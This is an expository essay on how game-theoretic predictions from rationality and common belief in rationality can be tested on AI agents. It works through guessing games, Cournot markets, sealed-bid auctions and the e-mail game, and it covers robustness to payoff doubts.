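# Testing Predictions That AI Agents Will Act Rationally in Games With Many Strategies

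## What a prediction from rationality says

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Economists developed much of it with people and firms in mind, but it can also be used to predict the behavior of AI agents, which are software systems, now usually built around a language model, that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. The usual method is to assume that everyone involved is rational, believes that the others are rational, and so on, and then to work out which choices are consistent with those assumptions. Such predictions are easy to make, but it is harder to say what an agent would have to do for one of them to be wrong, and the difficulty grows with the number of things the agent could do.

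The example here is a small game from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), with an AI agent as the first player. The agent picks a row, and an opponent who cannot see that choice picks a column. Each cell lists the agent's payoff first and the opponent's second.

| | left | centre | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| middle | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
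| bottom | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

A forecaster predicts that the agent will not choose bottom, assuming that the agent maximises its payoff and believes its opponent is rational. Right pays the opponent 0 whatever the agent does, and left always pays the opponent more, so a rational opponent never chooses right. If the opponent doesn't choose right, bottom pays the agent 0, while top and middle each pay at least 1.

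This forecast would be proved wrong only if the agent chose bottom. Even a thousand rounds of top or middle would be consistent with it.

But an agent that plays bottom may still be rational. It might have thought its opponent was fairly likely to play right. Bottom is the best row under some beliefs that give right a probability of at least 4/11 (about 36 per cent), and under no belief that gives it less. Or the agent may not be pursuing the payoffs the table assigns to it. An agent that cares only about how well its opponent does, and expects left, should choose bottom, because the opponent then gets 4 instead of 3. In either case the prediction has failed, and the forecaster still does not know which assumption to give up.

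### The terms

A player is anyone or anything whose choice affects the outcome. An action is a single choice, such as bottom. A strategy is a full plan that says what to do in every situation the player might face. In the table above, each player moves once without seeing what anyone else chose, so a strategy is just a choice of one action. In chess, a strategy has to include a move for every position the player might face.

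Payoffs measure how much a player values an outcome, for any reason, and need not match money or points. A payoff state is one possible set of values that every player places on every outcome. The table shows one payoff state. The agent that cares only about its opponent's score belongs to a different one, which has the same rows and columns but different payoffs.

A belief is a probability distribution over what the other players will do. (For a program this can be pure bookkeeping: nobody has to suppose more than that its choices fit some such distribution.) An action a is a best response to a belief p if no other action has a higher expected payoff, that is, if

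Σ p(b) · u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b) · u(a′, b) for every available action a′,

where u is the player's payoff and the sum runs over everything the others might do. Rationality means choosing a best response to one's own belief. It does not require that the belief be sensible or correct.

One action strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the others do. A random mixture of actions can also dominate. Suppose one action always gives 1, a second gives 4 or 0 depending on what the others do, and a third gives 0 when the second gives 4 and 4 when the second gives 0. Choosing between the second and third by coin toss gives 2 on average whatever the others do, so it strictly dominates the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states as a lemma that an action is strictly dominated exactly when no belief about what the others will do makes it a best response.

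Common belief in rationality means that everyone believes that everyone is rational, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on without end. In this literature, to believe something is to assign it probability 1. The forecast about bottom required only one layer of belief, held with moderate confidence, but longer arguments require more layers.

### Rationalizable actions

Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out in 1984 what these assumptions imply in general. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, assumed that players treat their opponents' choices as uncertain events, and that it is common knowledge that all players maximise expected payoff in the way the statistician Leonard Savage had set out for single decision makers. The actions compatible with these premises are called rationalizable. We find them by deleting every action that is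 not a best response to any belief about the other players' choices, then every action that is not a best response to any belief about the remaining actions, and repeating until no more can be deleted. In the opening game, this procedure deletes right, then bottom, and leaves top, middle, left and centre.

Tan and Werlang (1988), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*, tied each round of deletion to a layer of belief. A rational player chooses an action that survives one round. A player who is also certain that the others are rational chooses one that survives two, and each further layer of belief adds a round. Tan and Werlang also give the converse, which matters more for testing. Every action that survives all the rounds is a best response under some set of beliefs consistent with common belief in rationality at every layer. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability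 and Correlated Equilibria*, start from the same equivalence, credit its formal proof to earlier papers by Tan and Werlang and by Bernheim, and connect it with a kind of equilibrium. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007) have a matching result for players who are unsure of the payoffs.

So the surviving set is exactly what rationality and common belief in rationality allow. Predicting more requires further assumptions. Many applications assume a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to what the others actually do. The opening game has two obvious equilibria, top with left and middle with centre. But if the agent plays top expecting left, and the opponent plays centre expecting middle, each gets 1 instead of 3 because they guessed wrong about each other, even though neither was irrational. Bernheim objected that equilibrium rests on restrictions on players' expectations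 that rationality does not imply and that may or may not be plausible in a given game.

With three or more players, the equivalence with repeated deletion of strictly dominated actions holds only if a player may believe that the others' choices are correlated. Bernheim required each player to believe that the others choose independently. Suppose a third player, Charles, has three actions. The first gives him 2 if Ann plays up and Bob plays left, or if Ann plays down and Bob plays right, and 0 otherwise. The second gives him 3 if Ann plays up and 0 otherwise, and the third gives him 3 if Ann plays down and 0 otherwise. If he thinks the two combinations that give him 2 are equally likely and nothing else is possible, his expected payoff is 2 from the first action and 1.5 from each of the others. If he must treat Ann's and Bob's choices as independent, no belief makes the first action best.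 Allowing correlated beliefs looks like the safer choice for predictions about several copies of one language model, since copies that share their weights are likely to share their mistakes.

### The guessing game on 1 to 10

A longer elimination shows how much the prediction depends on the layers of belief. *Uncommon Belief in Rationality* (Shi and Naumov, 2024) uses a running example in which three agents each choose an integer from 1 to 10. Each agent wants its choice to be as close as possible to two thirds of the average of the other two choices.

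The others' average is at most 10, so the target is at most 6⅔. The number 7 is then always closer to the target than 8, 9 or 10, which rules out those three. If the others choose at most 7, the target is at most 4⅔, and 5 is always closer than 6 or 7. The remaining eliminations follow in the same way.

| What the forecaster assumes about an agent | Highest possible target | Choices left |
|---|---|---|
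| It is rational | 6⅔ | 1 to 7 |
| It also believes the others are rational | 4⅔ | 1 to 5 |
| One more layer of belief | 3⅓ | 1 to 3 |
| One more | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| One more | 1⅓ | 1 |

With common belief in rationality the prediction is as sharp as a prediction can be: everybody chooses 1. (The same procedure works when players may choose any real number in an interval, though it can then take infinitely many rounds.)

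If one of the three agents chooses arbitrarily and the other two know it, those two can still rule out 8, 9 and 10 for themselves. But at every round of reasoning they must allow that the third agent might choose 10, so their highest remaining choice falls only to 6 and then to 5. Shi and Naumov find that they can never rule out any number from 1 to 5. An agent that answers 5 therefore violates the prediction made under full common belief in rationality, but its answer can still be rational if it believes that one of the others chooses arbitrarily.

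An answer of 8 is much stronger evidence against rationality, but only under payoffs for which rationality alone excludes it. Suppose instead that the organiser gives a fixed prize to whichever agent lands closest to its target and nothing to the others. An agent that expects the other two to choose 10 has a target of 6⅔ and wins the whole prize with 8, so 8 is a best response. The instructions for the two payoff rules differ by one sentence, and a careless experimenter could easily write the wrong one.

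### What a failed prediction refutes

A prediction is falsifiable if it rules out at least one possible observation. "The agent will choose 1" rules out nine of the ten possible answers, and "The agent will not choose bottom" rules out one row in three. Some predictions from rationality rule out nothing. Bernheim reports a game, suggested to him by Mark Machina, in which two players each name a positive integer and the lower number wins. The only choice that makes much sense is 1. Yet 7 is a best response to an opponent who names 8, 8 is a best response to 9, and so on, so every positive integer is rationalizable. An agent that names 4,000 therefore does not refute the prediction that it will play a rationalizable strategy. Bernheim called the multiplicity of rationalizable strategies a severe problem for a predictive theory, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* makes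 the same criticism.

Where the prediction does exclude something, it follows from four assumptions taken together:

(actions as listed) and (payoffs as stated) and (beliefs as assumed) and (agent rational) ⇒ the choice lies in the predicted set.

A choice outside the set implies only that at least one of the four is false, and the observation alone does not show which. Experimental economists have long faced this problem. Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, points out that a test of a theory also relies on auxiliary assumptions, such as adequate payoffs and clear instructions, which people tend to raise only when they discuss the finished study.

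The best-known case is ultimatum bargaining, and Weibull (2000) describes a small version of it in *Testing game theory*. A proposer either splits a sum equally, which ends the game, or offers the responder 10 per cent. If the responder rejects the 10 per cent, both get nothing. Early experimenters predicted that the proposer would make the low offer and the responder would accept it. In experiments with games of this kind, many proposers offered much more than the minimum and many responders rejected small offers, and researchers announced that a game-theoretic solution had failed.

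Weibull replies that the prediction combined five assumptions: the responder prefers a little money to none; the responder acts on that preference; the proposer knows both of these things; the proposer prefers 90 per cent to half; and the proposer acts on what it knows and wants. The experiments rejected the five jointly, and the first is untrue of many people. The game can end in three ways, so each player can rank the endings in six ways, and the same rules are compatible with 36 different games. In some of these games, the theory predicts an equal split. If the responder would rather both players get nothing than accept 10 per cent, and the proposer knows this, an offer of half supports the solution it was supposed to refute.

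This reply makes the prediction impossible to refute if the analyst may rewrite the payoffs after seeing the choice, since an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes maximises its payoff whatever it does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that game theory has no empirical content if payoffs can be freely reinterpreted. That conditional claim seems right, so the forecaster has to commit to the payoffs, or at least to a limited range of payoff states, before the agent moves.

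A player's beliefs can affect its choice even when one strategy strictly dominates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0, so defection strictly dominates. But a player who is convinced that the other's choice will match its own compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. The lemma about dominance assumes that no player believes this, which is a mild assumption for two human strangers. But the belief may well be true for two copies of one model that receive the same prompt.

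### Actions and plans without a list

That leaves the list of actions. Laboratory experimenters can mostly take it for granted because they give their subjects a form with two boxes, but someone predicting an AI agent's behavior can't. A language model acts by producing text, and in many set-ups some of that text is a tool call, which asks other software to run a program, search the web or send a message. An agent asked to pick a row can answer "bottom", but it can also refuse, propose a deal, or look up how its opponent played last time. The forecaster needs a rule for sorting all these outputs into the game's three rows, so testing the prediction also tests that rule.

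Omitting an option from the game can reverse a forecast. Suppose that in the opening game the opponent has a fourth option that nobody wrote down. It gives the opponent 5 whatever the agent does, and gives the agent 4 for playing bottom and 0 for playing either of the other rows. A rational opponent will always take the fourth option, so the agent's only rationalizable choice is bottom, the one row the forecaster excluded.

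The number of options is also far larger. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of twenty tokens. The number of strategies grows even faster, because each choice can depend on everything the agent has seen. If an agent can make one of ten tool calls at each of three steps, and each call can return one of ten replies, the agent has one possible situation at the first step, 100 at the second and 10,000 at the third. A strategy fixes a choice in all 10,101 situations, so there are 10 to the power of 10,101 strategies. No forecaster can be sure of the payoffs of every one. Instead of assuming that payoffs are known, theorists often go to the other extreme and assume a richness condition, under which every action is strictly dominant in some payoff state.

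No one observes a whole strategy, either. One run of this agent shows what it does in three situations, one at each step, but not what it would do in the other 10,098.

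## Working out what rationality excludes when payoffs are known

Suppose for now that the forecaster has the right list of actions and knows what every outcome is worth to every player. The forecaster can then calculate what rationality excludes. The number of actions has very little effect on how much is excluded. In some games with infinitely many actions, rationality excludes all but one. In others that look almost the same, further reasoning excludes nothing more after the first obvious exclusion.

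### Deleting actions from an infinite list

Repeatedly deleting actions that are not a best response to any belief about the remaining actions works the same way when the list of actions is infinite. Nobody can check such a list entry by entry, but this is often unnecessary. In *Sensitivity of Equilibrium Behavior to Higher-Order Beliefs in Nice Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz study games in which each player picks a number from an interval and the payoff is continuous and strictly concave in the player's own number. Strict concavity means that each belief has exactly one best response and that the expected payoff falls on both sides of it. In these games, the actions that survive each round form an interval, and each is a best response to a single definite guess about what the others will do, so the next two examples follow only the endpoints.

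Each round of elimination after the first still adds one layer of belief in rationality. If the payoffs are right and an agent takes an action eliminated in round k, the agent cannot both be rational and hold k − 1 layers of that belief. Elimination in round 1 requires no assumptions about other players, so taking an action eliminated in that round counts against the agent's own rationality.

### Guessing a number from 0 to 100

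Each player in a large group chooses any number from 0 to 100. A player's target is two thirds of the average of the others' numbers, and the player loses the square of the distance between its number and that target. Its best response is therefore two thirds of the average it expects.

Nobody can expect an average above 100, so no rational player goes above 66⅔. Every number x up to 66⅔ survives, because it is the best response to everyone else choosing 1.5x. In round 2 no player expects an average above 66⅔, and the bound drops to about 44.4. Each further round multiplies it by two thirds:

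highest number left after k rounds = 100 × (2/3)ᵏ.

(Experimenters usually average everybody's numbers, including the player's own. With n players the factor is then 2(n − 1)/(3n − 2), which is 0.57 for three players and 0.664 for a hundred, so in a large group the difference hardly matters.)

Only 0 survives every round, but other answers remain after any finite number of rounds. The bound first falls below 1 in round 12, which requires eleven layers of belief.

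| Answer | Rounds it survives | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | none | rationality |
| 50 | 1 | rationality with one layer of belief |
| 33 | 2 | rationality with two layers |
| 22 | 3 | rationality with three layers |
| 1 | 11 | rationality with eleven layers |
| 0 | all | nothing |

The table sets an upper limit on an agent's layers of belief but no lower limit. An agent that answers 22 holds fewer than three layers and may hold none. It may expect an average of 33 for no good reason, and a language model may answer 0 because it has read about the game.

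Bernheim proved that the gradual approach to a limit is typical. If payoffs are continuous and the action sets are bounded and include their endpoints, enough rounds will leave only actions within any chosen distance of the rationalizable ones. He doubted that players would in practice check enough layers for anyone to rely on this. A forecaster can allow for that by stopping after fewer rounds. The forecast "at most 30" requires only two layers of belief, so it is much safer than "0".

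All of this depends on the squared loss. Experimenters more often pay a fixed prize to whoever comes closest. Seel and Tsakas show in *Rationalizability and Nash equilibria in guessing games* (2017) that the first round then deletes only the number 100 and later rounds delete nothing. For example, if everybody else chooses 99.5, two thirds of the average is about 66, which is closer to 99 than to 99.5, so a player who chooses 99 wins the whole prize. A player can likewise win with any number below 100 if everybody else chooses a certain slightly higher number.

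Restricting the answers to whole numbers lets elimination resume, but each round removes only one number, first 100, then 99, and so on. With four or more players, it stops after 99 rounds with 0 and 1 left. The answer 50 is eliminated in round 51, so ruling it out takes rationality plus at least fifty layers of belief, whereas under the squared loss it took only one layer. An experimenter who pays a prize but uses the table above to interpret the answers will badly misjudge the depth of reasoning.

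The familiar bound holds again under the further assumption that players avoid weakly dominated numbers, meaning those for which some other number never does worse and sometimes does better. Bernheim points out that choosing a weakly dominated action is not strictly irrational, since a player may be certain that the cases in which it does worse will not arise.

Changing the target matters even more. The target could instead be four thirds of the average, with the same prize and whole numbers. Seel and Tsakas find that no answer is ever deleted when the multiplier is at least 1 and at most half the number of players, a range they call the "experimenter's nightmare". The economist Rosemarie Nagel ran a version like this in her 1995 experiments, with 15 to 18 players, so all 101 answers were rationalizable. Once the multiplier exceeds half the number of players, only 100 survives. The same 101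 actions can therefore leave one, two or 101 survivors, depending on the multiplier and the number of players.

### Two firms and three firms

The next example changes only the number of players. Several firms sell the same product, and each chooses an output from 0 to 1 without seeing the others' choices. The price is 1 minus total output, and production costs nothing. The price may go below zero, as it does when sellers pay to have a surplus taken away. Economists call this Cournot competition.

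If a firm produces q and its rivals produce T between them, its profit is q(1 − q − T). That is highest at

q = (1 − T)/2,

or at 0 if T is more than 1. A firm that is unsure about T uses the total it expects. A firm with no rivals would produce 1/2, the monopoly output.

With two firms, T is the output of a single rival and lies between 0 and 1, so round 1 leaves outputs from 0 to 1/2. If the rival produces at most 1/2, any output below 1/4 is too low, so round 2 leaves 1/4 to 1/2. If the rival produces at least 1/4, any output above 3/8 is too high, so round 3 leaves 1/4 to 3/8. In general, if the interval runs from l to h before a round, it runs from (1 − h)/2 to (1 − l)/2 after it, which is half as wide. Every interval contains 1/3, which is the best response to itself, so the intervals shrink to 1/3.

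With three firms, round 1 again leaves outputs from 0 to 1/2, but the two rivals' total output T can now be anything from 0 to 1. Any output q from 0 to 1/2 is a firm's best choice if it expects each rival to produce 1/2 − q, which is also in that range. So neither round 2 nor any later round deletes anything.

| After round | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
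| 3 | 1/4 to 3/8 | 0 to 1/2 |
| 4 | 5/16 to 3/8 | 0 to 1/2 |
| 5 | 5/16 to 11/32 | 0 to 1/2 |
| every round | 1/3 | 0 to 1/2 |

Bernheim derived both results and showed that every output up to the monopoly level also survives with any larger number of firms. The three-firm game has one equilibrium, in which each firm produces 1/4, but the reasoning does not rule out any other output up to the monopoly level.

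Of these two markets, only the one with two firms can test whether agents believe their rivals are rational. In that market, producing 0.1 can be rational only if the agent expects its rival to produce 0.8, which no rational rival would do, so the choice is incompatible with rationality and one layer of belief in rationality. An output of 0.45 is eliminated in round 3, so it is incompatible with rationality and two layers of belief. In the three-firm market, only outputs above 1/2 are eliminated, all of them in round 1. No output by a rational firm could therefore be evidence against common belief in rationality, however many such markets the experimenter ran.

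Allowing negative prices also matters. If the price stops at zero instead, a firm that expects a rival to produce 1 earns nothing whatever it does. Every output, including 1, is then a best response, so no output is excluded, even with two firms.

### How strongly best responses react

The difference between two firms and three comes from the slope of the best response. Each extra unit that a firm expects from its rivals lowers its own best output by half a unit. If the forecaster has narrowed each firm's output to an interval of width w, a firm with one rival expects that rival's output to vary by at most w, so its own best output can vary by w/2. With two rivals, their total output can vary by 2w, so the firm's best output can vary by w and the interval does not shrink. With three rivals, the range would be 3w/2, and the interval would grow if it did not already cover everything from 0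 to the monopoly output.

Weinstein and Yildiz show this growth by starting with a narrow interval around the equilibrium output and applying the best responses repeatedly. When the number of rivals times the size of the slope is more than 1, which here means four or more firms, the interval spreads until it runs from 0 to the monopoly output. Even a forecaster who was nearly sure of the equilibrium would lose that knowledge by reasoning about best responses. Weinstein and Yildiz also prove that slight doubts about payoffs can have the same effect.

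The guessing game in which losses grow with distance from the target works the same way. A player's best response moves by two thirds of any change in the average it expects, so the interval of possible guesses shrinks with each round of elimination. If the target were four thirds of the average, uncertainty about the others' guesses would produce greater uncertainty about the player's own guess, and every number from 0 to 100 would survive.

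So the number of firms does not by itself determine whether the game has a single prediction. Suppose each of the three firms also has a production cost of q²/2. Its best output becomes (1 − T)/3, so if each of its two rivals' outputs can vary by w, its best output varies by only 2w/3. Round 1 leaves outputs from 0 to 1/3, round 2 leaves 1/9 to 1/3, and round 3 leaves 1/9 to 7/27. The intervals keep shrinking toward the single prediction of 1/5, whereas half the range survives without this cost.

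Bernheim gives a general condition of this kind. It compares any two lists of what each player might do with the lists of everybody's best responses to them. If the best-response lists are always closer together than the original lists by a factor of more than √(n − 1), where n is the number of players, then exactly one action per player survives. With two players, the best-response lists only need to be closer together than the originals in every case. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The guessing game with squared losses fails it with four or more players but still narrows to 0.

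He doubted that such conditions often hold. He showed that when best responses vary smoothly, a game with more than one equilibrium has a continuum of rationalizable actions. The same is true if the equilibrium is unique but unstable, meaning that players who keep responding to one another's last move drift away from it.

### Bids in a sealed auction

In an auction, the reasoning can rule out high bids without ruling out any low ones. In *Rationalizable Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2000) analyze an auction with two bidders and one object. Each bidder knows its own value for the object, s, but knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Both submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays what it bid. In equilibrium, each bids s/2.

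Besides common belief in rationality, they assume that every bidder expects any positive bid to have some chance of winning, and that everyone is certain of this. Without this assumption, a bidder sure of losing could bid more than the object is worth to them at no expected cost. With it, the bids that survive round 1 are the positive bids below s.

In round 2, the most pessimistic belief a bidder can still hold is that the rival bids almost its full value. Under that belief, a bid of b wins with probability of about b and earns about b(s − b) on average. The best bid is s/2, which earns about s²/4. Any other belief the bidder can still hold is more favorable, so it can always expect at least s²/4. A bid of b can never earn more than s − b, even if it is certain to win, so round 2 eliminates bids above s − s²/4.

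Rationality does not exclude any positive bid below that bound. A bidder can justify a fairly high bid b by believing that rivals with low values bid nearly their full values, while those with higher values bid just under b. Under that belief, b is almost certain to win, and a noticeably lower bid would lose too often to be worth the saving.

Repeating the step with the new bound gives the next bound. For a bidder with a value of 1, the bound falls from 1 to 0.75 and then to about 0.70, and Battigalli and Siniscalchi report that it barely moves after the fourth round. They also prove that, for a bidder with value s, every positive bid up to at least s − s²/2 survives every round. With a value of 0.6, for example, the equilibrium bid is 0.3, but every bid between 0 and 0.42 is rationalizable. If this bidder bids 0.65, the bid conflicts with rationality or with the added assumption. A bid of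 0.55 survives round 1 but fails in round 2, where the limit is 0.51, so it conflicts with the belief that the rival meets both assumptions. A bid of 0.01 conflicts with none of these assumptions, since the bidder may expect its rival to bid less.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi think this may help explain laboratory auctions, where bids persistently depart from the equilibrium for risk-neutral bidders, and bidders with high values bid a smaller fraction of their value than those with low values. Their upper bounds on bids follow the same pattern. A bidder with a value of 0.2 can rationalize a bid of nearly 0.18, or 90 per cent of its value, while one with a value of 1 cannot rationalize a bid above about 70 per cent. This is rather weak support for the theory, though, because the theory allows almost any low bid, so the data were unlikely to contradict it.

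Here too, a small change in the rules can sharpen the prediction. *Rationalizable outcomes of large private-value first-price discrete auctions* (Dekel and Wolinsky, 2003) considers auctions with a fixed, finite set of possible bids. It gives a condition on beliefs about values under which, with enough bidders, only the highest available bid below the bidder's own value survives. A lowest bid helps because deletion can start there. If everyone else makes the lowest bid, a bidder who joins them has only a small chance of winning the tie, while a bid one step higher wins outright. Once the lowest bid is deleted, the same argument applies to the next. When any positive amount is allowed, there is no lowest positive bid to delete first, and low bids survive however many bidders take part. *On Rationalizability and Beliefs in Discrete Private-Value First-Price Auctions* (Robles and Shimoji, 2012)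 gives other conditions for a single surviving bid, some of which do not need many bidders.

So extra players make the prediction less precise in the market without costs, but more precise in the auction with a fixed list of bids.

### When the procedure works for infinite sets

With infinitely many actions, a best response may not exist. Suppose an agent may name any number below 1 and receives that amount. Whatever it names, a higher number would have been better, so round 1 deletes every action. Any behaviour would then "refute" rationality, but only because the game is badly specified.

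The usual remedy is to require compact action sets and continuous payoffs. An interval is compact if it is bounded and includes its endpoints. Payoffs are continuous if a small change in any player's action changes them only slightly. Bernheim proved that under these conditions at least one action per player survives, and that the actions that survive every finite round are exactly the rationalizable ones.

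Without them, even infinitely many rounds may not be enough. Suppose Bob and Charles each either name a positive whole number or stop. Stopping pays 0. Naming n pays 1 if the other named n − 1, and −1 otherwise. Naming 1 always pays −1, so it is deleted in round 1. Naming 2 pays 1 only against 1, so it is deleted in round 2, and so on. Ann can bet that Bob will name a number. The bet pays 1 if he does and −1 if he stops, and not betting pays 0. After any finite number of rounds, Bob still has numbers left, so betting survives. Infinitely many rounds delete all the numbers and leave Bob only stopping, and it then takes one more round to delete Ann's bet.

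If an agent in Ann's position bets, we can't tell which layer of belief failed, because the bet is compatible with rationality and any finite number of layers, and is ruled out only by all of them together. Barton Lipman first noticed that elimination can need such extra rounds, and *Common Beliefs and Public Announcements in Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets* (Apt and Zvesper, 2018) allows for them in its general treatment. The paper also distinguishes two versions of the procedure. One compares an action with all the player's original actions, and the other only with those that have survived so far. The two versions give the same answer in compact games with continuous payoffs.

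In infinite games, surviving the procedure may not be equivalent to being compatible with rationality and common belief in rationality. A test needs only the easier direction, that players who meet those assumptions choose actions that survive. Apt and Zvesper prove a version of this for arbitrary action sets, provided that elimination continues for as many rounds as necessary. So choosing an eliminated action violates the assumptions in infinite games too.

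It is harder to prove that every surviving strategy is compatible with those assumptions. If some were not, the surviving set would be too large and a sharper prediction might be possible. Zoble (2025), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*, summarizes what mathematicians know about this for two-player games. The equivalence holds for compact action sets and continuous payoffs. Itai Arieli extended it to bounded continuous payoffs on any Polish space, such as the real line or the set of all infinite sequences of whole numbers.

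Zoble's December 2025 paper also considers payoffs that may jump. The equivalence still holds if payoffs are bounded and are limits of sequences of continuous functions, and if the action sets are also locally compact, which roughly means compact in the neighbourhood of each point. This covers a sealed-bid auction between two bidders who know each other's values and choose bids from a bounded interval, since the payoff jumps only when one bid overtakes the other. More than twenty years earlier, Battigalli and Siniscalchi could not use the standard theorem for their auctions because of such jumps, so they had to prove directly that the rounds lead to the rationalizable bids.

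Whether the equivalence holds for all games with bounded payoffs depends on the axioms of set theory. Zoble shows that it fails for some such game if one assumes the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. The usual axioms neither prove nor refute that claim.

Someone forecasting how AI agents will act is unlikely to encounter such a game. If an agent's only action is to send one message of limited length, its action set is finite. If the length is unlimited, the set is infinite but discrete, so every bounded payoff function on it is continuous and Arieli's theorem applies.

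## Checking whether the prediction survives small doubts about payoffs

The calculations so far assumed that everyone knows the payoffs, that everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. A forecaster may find out what an agent thinks the payoffs are, and perhaps what it thinks the other agents think they are, but can't check every level and must assume the rest. In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, Weinstein and Yildiz work out how much a prediction depends on those assumptions. If the forecaster has ruled out no payoffs in advance, the actions ruled out by deletion stay ruled out despite small doubts, but a prediction that rules out more can fail because of a doubt at a level of belief the forecaster can't check.

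### Orders of belief

A player's first-order belief is the probability it gives to each payoff state. Its second-order belief also covers the other players' first-order beliefs, its third-order belief also covers their second-order beliefs, and so on. A type specifies a player's beliefs at every order. These orders concern payoffs, whereas the layers of belief in the guessing games concerned rationality. From here on, common belief in rationality holds, and the only doubts are about payoffs.

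Suppose two AI agents each receive instructions that contain a payoff table and the sentence "The other agent has received exactly these instructions." An agent that trusts this sentence completely is certain of the payoffs at every order. But it might instead have a third-order doubt, suspecting that the other agent suspects the sentence is false. Neither agent doubts the table itself, so an experimenter who asked them only about the payoffs would not detect this doubt.

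### The e-mail game

Two players each attack or refrain. Refraining pays 0. Attacking pays θ if the other player attacks too and θ − 1 if it doesn't, where the number θ is the payoff state. Weinstein and Yildiz take this game from Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme. A player who thinks the other will attack with probability q expects

qθ + (1 − q)(θ − 1) = θ − (1 − q)

from attacking, so attacking is a best response when q is at least 1 − θ.

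If everyone knows that θ is 2/5, and knows that everyone knows it, and so on, a player should attack only if it thinks the other will attack with probability at least 3/5. Both actions are rationalizable, and it is an equilibrium for both players to attack or for both to refrain. If θ were −2/5, a player would lose by attacking even if the other attacked too, so refraining would be strictly dominant. If θ were 6/5, even a lone attacker would gain 1/5, so attacking would be strictly dominant.

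In 1989 Ariel Rubinstein used his electronic mail game to show how a distant doubt can determine the outcome in such a case. In Weinstein and Yildiz's version, θ is −2/5 or 2/5 with equal probability, and only player 1 sees which. If θ is 2/5, player 1's computer automatically sends player 2 a message, and each computer then automatically answers every message it receives. Each message has a 50% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. The players then choose their actions.

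A player waiting for an answer can't tell whether its message or the answer got lost. Its message had a probability of 1/2 of getting lost. The answer could get lost only if the message arrived, so the probability of that was 1/4. The player therefore assigns probability 2/3 to its message having been lost. By the same calculation, if player 2 has received nothing, it assigns probability 2/3 to θ being −2/5.

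Player 1 refrains if it sees −2/5. Player 2 refrains if it has received nothing, because player 1 has probably seen −2/5 and refrained. If player 1 has sent one message and heard nothing back, it thinks player 2 will attack with probability at most 1/3, well short of the 3/5 it needs to attack, so it refrains. The same step applies to every later player in the chain, so nobody ever attacks, however many messages get through.

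If we change −2/5 to 6/5 and leave everything else alone, everybody attacks. Player 1 attacks if it sees 6/5, and player 2 attacks if it has received nothing. Every later player attacks too, because it expects an attack with probability at least 2/3, which is more than 3/5.

| Player | Most that attacking can pay if the alternative is −2/5 | Least that attacking can pay if the alternative is 6/5 |
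|---|---|---|
| Player 1, having seen the alternative | −2/5 | 1/5 |
| Player 2, having received nothing | −4/5 | 3/5 |
| Every later player in the chain | −4/15 | 1/15 |

A player 2 that has received ten messages and sent ten knows that θ is 2/5, knows that player 1 knows it, and so on through twenty orders. A forecaster who could examine all twenty orders could not distinguish these beliefs from common knowledge. Yet this player must refrain in one version of the game and attack in the other.

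### The richness condition

The e-mail game works because θ might have been a number that makes one action strictly dominant. Weinstein and Yildiz assume this for every action in the game. Their richness condition requires that, for every player i and every action a of that player, there is a payoff state θᵃ with

uᵢ(θᵃ, a, b) > uᵢ(θᵃ, a′, b)

for every other action a′ of player i and every combination b of the others' actions.

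In a one-shot game, the condition holds if the forecaster excludes no payoff function. For any action, one of the possible functions gives a payoff of 1 for that action and 0 for every other, whatever the other players do. In the opening game, for example, one payoff state gives the agent 1 for bottom and 0 for top or middle. This state can be very unlikely, as long as the forecaster can't rule it out.

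The result depends on this condition. If 2/5 is the only possible value of θ, each player has only one possible type, whose beliefs at every order are certain that θ is 2/5. There are then no doubts to consider, so both actions remain rationalizable. A forecaster with good grounds for excluding some payoffs can sometimes predict more. The condition can also fail in games with several stages, because two plans earn the same payoff if they differ only in a situation that never arises.

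### Deleting actions type by type

When players are unsure of the payoffs, an action can be reasonable for one type and unreasonable for another, so the deletion procedure needs a separate list of actions for each type. Weinstein and Yildiz use interim correlated rationalizability, which Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris analyze in detail in their 2007 paper of the same name. "Interim" refers to the stage at which each player already holds its beliefs.

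In round 0, every type keeps every action. In each later round, a type keeps an action only if that action is a best response to some joint belief about the payoff state, the other players' types and the other players' actions. The joint belief has to meet two conditions:

- It agrees with what the type already believes about the payoff state and the other players' types.
- It gives probability 1 to the other players taking actions that their types kept in the previous round.

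A type's rationalizable actions are the ones it keeps through every round. If only one payoff state is possible, the procedure is the ordinary one with correlated beliefs.

"Correlated" here also means that a player may think the others' actions are linked to the payoff state. Dekel and colleagues give an example with two equally likely states, which neither player can observe. Player 1 has a safe action that always yields 3/5 and a risky action that yields 1 if player 2 plays left in the first state or right in the second, and 0 otherwise. If player 2's choice is independent of the state, the risky action yields 1/2 on average, less than the safe action's 3/5. But if player 1 suspects that player 2's choice follows the state, the risky action's expected payoff can be as high as 1, so interim correlated rationalizability keeps it.

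Dekel and colleagues defend allowing this correlation, even though player 2 can't see the state. Player 1 does not know what determines player 2's choice, they argue, so it has no reason to treat that choice as independent of the state. They also show that if independence is required, the prediction can change even when beliefs about payoffs do not. In the same example, splitting each player into two types that hold identical beliefs about payoffs at every order makes the risky action acceptable even under independence. Under the correlated definition, such splitting does not change which actions are acceptable.

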